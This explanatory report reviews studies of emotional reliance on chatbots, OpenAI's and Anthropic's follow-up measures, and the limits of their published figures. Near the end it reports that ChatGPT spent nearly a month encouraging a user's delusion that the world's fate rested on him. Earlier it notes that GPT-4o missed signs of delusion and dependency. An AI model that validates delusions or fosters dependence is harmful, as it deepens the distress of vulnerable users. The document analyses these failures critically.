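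People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and relied on the chatbot slightly more. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions, not the warmest one. But after four weeks, the warmer versions had no discernible effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or well-being.

Kirk and colleagues also found that a minority of people came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when a warm chatbot is combined with emotional topics. A group this small could easily go unnoticed in an average.

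The two trials found different effects of conversation topic. Fang and colleagues found less dependence with personal topics than with open-ended ones. Kirk and colleagues found 8.6 points more reliance with emotional topics than with political ones, and slightly worse emotional health. The trials used different comparison groups, and Kirk's measure of reliance includes acting on the chatbot's advice, which people are more likely to do after discussing a personal problem than after debating government policy. Fang's result may also be due to chance, given the problem with its standard errors, so it is weak evidence that personal conversations protect people from dependence.

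### Attachment or addiction?

Researchers disagree about what AI dependence scales measure. A 2026 review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes studies in which people felt "incompleteness" when they couldn't reach an AI system. Some researchers treat this as a sign of an emotional bond, but people may also miss a tool because they can't finish their work without it. According to the review of mental health harms that cites Dong's meta-analysis, scales adapted from addiction research can fail to distinguish emotional dependence from practical reliance.

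*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) notes that people also turn to chatbots to manage distress or to feel heard. It cites researchers who argue that chatbots can do some of what close relationships do, but without reciprocity or mutual obligation. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) instead compares such use with addiction, because chatbots share features with established behavioural addictions, such as constant availability and fast, personal feedback. These features make addiction plausible, but a service can have them without most of its users losing control.

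The trial measured both problematic use and emotional dependence. The questions on problematic use cover lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down, which are closer to addiction than to attachment. The average score was 1.20 on a scale that starts at 1, so few participants reported much of this. The questions on emotional dependence are more ambiguous. A translator who uses ChatGPT all day could agree that "I always need the chatbot to be available" without feeling anything for it, and that answer would raise her score just as it would for someone who depends on it emotionally.

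## What did OpenAI and other labs do with the results?

OpenAI later added break reminders to ChatGPT, trained its models to discourage unhealthy attachment and began testing for it before releasing new models. When it announced these changes, it said little about whether the study had prompted them. Journalists who interviewed staff traced the break reminders to the study. OpenAI credited "prior work" for its new training guidelines on attachment but did not name that work in the text. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, cited the study, mainly to say that its own results agreed.

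### Break reminders

In a November 2025 New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety researchers said the study had given them the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been doing.

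The critics' objection to the design is reasonable, since the trial's link between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation. Their objection that the trial was too small is harder to defend, because a trial with 981 people can detect modest average effects, though not rare and severe ones. In any case, a break reminder has little downside and OpenAI could easily withdraw it, so it needs much less evidence than a restriction such as a daily limit.

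The reminders began on August 4, 2025, more than four months after the study came out. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which announced them, shows a pop-up with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI admitted there that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it didn't mention the study, so the evidence for a connection comes from what staff told the newspaper.

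The reminders also don't quite match the trial's findings, which concern total time rather than session length. They may never appear to someone who opens ChatGPT forty times a day for three minutes at a time, which adds up to two hours, but they probably will appear to someone who spends one long afternoon on a tax return. OpenAI didn't say how long a session must last to trigger a reminder, or whether it expected many people to stop.

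In the same post, OpenAI said it cares less about how much time people spend on ChatGPT than about whether they get what they came for. But it also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. People who depend on ChatGPT return every day too, so that measure cannot separate usefulness from dependence.

### The October 2025 update

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a larger change in October, when the company updated how GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, responds to psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and *emotional reliance*. OpenAI uses the last term for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations.

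For each area, OpenAI wrote a "taxonomy", a detailed guide to what such conversations look like and which replies are desirable. It says the taxonomy for emotional reliance builds on "our prior work". This most likely refers to the study with MIT, because OpenAI had never examined its users' emotional attachment before that study. If so, the study influenced ChatGPT's behavior most directly through this taxonomy.

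The taxonomy is harder to apply than the study's classifiers because it requires distinguishing healthy engagement from a concerning pattern. The Pet Name classifier, for example, returns yes for any pet name, harmless or not.

OpenAI followed five steps in each area:

1. Map the possible harms.
2. Begin to measure them, using tests, data from real conversations and user research.
3. Have outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
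4. Train the model further and change the product to reduce the risks.
5. Measure again, and repeat the work where needed.

More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the models' answers or advised on the approach. In OpenAI's example of the result, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks why talking to it feels easier. That question could help the user think about their relationships, but it also keeps the conversation going.

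OpenAI also revised its *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how its models should behave, to say explicitly that they should support and respect users' real-world relationships. This theme is similar to the trial's finding that heavier users came to socialise less, but OpenAI called it a longstanding goal and didn't attribute it to the study. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post on people's bonds with ChatGPT, OpenAI made a general commitment to do more social science research and use the findings to inform the Model Spec.

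Finally, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests that it runs before releasing a model.

### What the October figures measure

OpenAI published five main figures on emotional reliance:

| Measure | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who showed possible heightened attachment | 0.15% | – |
| Messages that showed it | 0.03% | – |
| Replies in real use that did not fully comply with the taxonomy | About 80% fewer | GPT-5 of August 15, 2025 |
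| Compliance on an automated test with over 1,000 difficult conversations | 97% | 50% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Replies to difficult conversations that experts considered undesirable | 42% fewer (*n* = 507) | GPT-4o |

The first figure amounts to 1,500 people in every million weekly users. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases, so some of these people were probably not unusually attached. The figure also covers only one week. Over a year, the share of a stable user base showing attachment could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed it every week, to nearly 8%, if they were different people each week. OpenAI's figures don't show where in that range the true share falls.

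These percentages also can't be compared with the study's activation rates. Suppose a man has 20 conversations with ChatGPT in a week and sends 200 messages in total. In one message he writes that he would rather talk to ChatGPT than to his friends. His activation rate for the Prefer Chatbot classifier is 5%, because one of his 20 conversations contains the cue. If OpenAI's newer system flags the message, he counts as one user towards the 0.15%, and one of his 200 messages counts towards the 0.03%.

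The two measurements also cover different behaviour and different people. The study counted cues as mild as warm thanks, in English conversations by people who used Advanced Voice Mode. The October figures cover possible signs of heightened attachment among all of ChatGPT's weekly users, so the low percentages are not evidence that emotional use declined after the study. OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with the October figures either.

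The 80% reduction has no published starting rate, so it could be a fall from 50% to 10% or from 1% to 0.2%. Those would mean very different things for users.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact scores on the automated test as 0.507 for the older model and 0.976 for the updated one. It explains that OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled poorly, which is partly why the older model scored so low. The test shows that the update fixed many known failures, but it is less good at revealing new ones because conversations that the older models handled well were less likely to be included.

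The experts judged the new model less favourably. A 42% reduction means it still gave 58% as many undesired replies as GPT-4o. The experts probably applied a stricter standard than the automated test or saw harder cases. If they had judged the same cases by the same standard, the new model would have failed about 2.4% of the time and GPT-4o about 4%. The August version of GPT-5 failed about half the time on the automated test, and it is hard to believe that GPT-4o was so much better.

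The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often, reaching the same conclusion about a reply 71 to 77% of the time across the three areas. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so this is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The 97% compliance figure means that an automated grader rated 97% of replies as following OpenAI's taxonomy, and clinicians might well dispute some of those replies.

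The MIT lab behind the original study also tested the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the lab found significant improvement in conversations that imitated mental health crises, but that the model still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

All these tests evaluate the model's replies. None tracks users to measure whether better replies leave them less attached or less lonely. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some reason to expect an effect on attachment, but not on loneliness.

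### Testing later models

In 2026 OpenAI made the test more like a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who respond to the model and try to draw out bad replies. A grader checks every reply from the model, whereas the standard tests check only the last one. OpenAI introduced these simulations because models were already scoring close to the maximum on some of the earlier tests and because some problems may appear only after many messages. The simulations are therefore more relevant to heavy users than a test of single replies.

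OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of replies that complied with policy on emotional reliance:

| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.3% |

The last step raises the share of bad replies from 0.5% to 3.7%. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation with 20 replies would rise from about 10% to 53%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower. The simulated users are also much more provocative than typical ones.

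OpenAI says the decline was not statistically significant and that it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. It doesn't give the number of simulated conversations, so readers can't judge how large a decline the test could have detected.

The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT 5.5* that the model's scores on the mental health tests had not improved, and pointed out that the tests measure only whether the model violated policy. A reply that follows policy can still be unhelpful to someone who is lonely.

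By September 2026 OpenAI was also testing separately for emotional reliance among teenagers, whom the 2025 study had excluded. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists emotional reliance among six areas with dedicated tests for users under 18, and reports that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships. For users of any age, the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships".

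### The Model Spec of October 2026

The following month, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a Model Spec reorganised around five values, two of which bear on emotional reliance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises "human agency" as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and "care" as attending to the circumstances of those affected.

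These values could conflict. Suppose a widower tells ChatGPT that he has stopped seeing his friends because he prefers its company. A caring model might encourage him to call one of them, but respect for his agency limits how hard it should push. Under the new Spec, models should not privately decide what someone "really" wants, but they may raise things the person might have overlooked. This suggests ChatGPT could mention what he may be losing and leave the decision to him.

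Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 guidance on real-world relationships has probably survived in substance. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

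### Anthropic's study of Claude

Anthropic published its own study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), three months after OpenAI and MIT published theirs. An automated system sorted about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and classed 2.9% as affective. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic said its results aligned with those of OpenAI and MIT, which had also found low rates of emotional engagement.

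The results agree only loosely, because Anthropic counted types of conversation and OpenAI counted emotional cues. Anthropic's category includes coaching and relationship advice, so a calm question about how to raise a problem with a colleague could count as affective without triggering any of OpenAI's classifiers. Anthropic's study also covered only text, and Claude's users mostly came for work. Both studies support the claim that most chatbot conversations are not emotional, but Anthropic's 2.9% figure doesn't independently confirm any particular number in OpenAI's results.

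Anthropic did more to validate its labels. Its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that human raters and the automated system agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time, in a set of 100 conversations that users had chosen to share. But a random 100 conversations would contain only about three affective ones, so even good overall agreement would be weak evidence for Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations are affective.

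Anthropic also cited OpenAI's finding that emotional topics were more common in voice conversations as a reason adding voice could change how people use Claude. It did not mention that the difference disappeared in the trial, where people were randomly assigned to voice or text.

### Can a sample of conversations reveal heavy users?

Anthropic did not analyse individual users, which it said made emotional dependency difficult to study. It reported that its sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category. From this it concluded that a small number of power users had not driven its results, though it said such users might still exist.

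A random sample of conversations will tend to produce a low average like this even when use is highly concentrated. For example, a platform might have 1,000 heavy users who each have 100 affective conversations in two weeks, and 100,000 light users who each have one. The heavy users would be about 1% of all users but account for half of the 200,000 affective conversations.

A random sample of one conversation in every 200 would contain about 500 conversations from light users, all from different people, and about 500 from heavy users. Each heavy user has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, chance of appearing at least once, so the 500 heavy-user conversations would come from about 394 people. The sample would therefore have about 1,000 conversations from 894 users, an average of 1.12 per user. If nobody had more than one affective conversation, the average would be 1.00.

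In the full data, a heavy user has 100 times as many affective conversations as a light user. In the sample, that difference almost disappears, because most heavy users appear once or not at all. Half of the sampled conversations still come from the heaviest 1% of users, so a small group could drive the results even with an average below 1.15 conversations per user. The average would be more informative if Anthropic had sampled a large share of all conversations, but it didn't publish what share it sampled.

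To measure how concentrated emotional use is, a lab has to choose users first and then count all their conversations, as OpenAI did for its power users. Anthropic said it would use later studies to learn what "extreme" emotional use looks like. OpenAI's October 2025 figures count users only by whether they showed signs of attachment in a given week, so they don't repeat the earlier analysis either.

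People outside the labs can study complete chat histories if users share them. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, with Brooks's permission. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. Delusions are a different problem from emotional reliance, and one case can't be used to estimate how common either is. But Adler could read the flagged messages. The design of OpenAI's platform study prevented its researchers from doing this.
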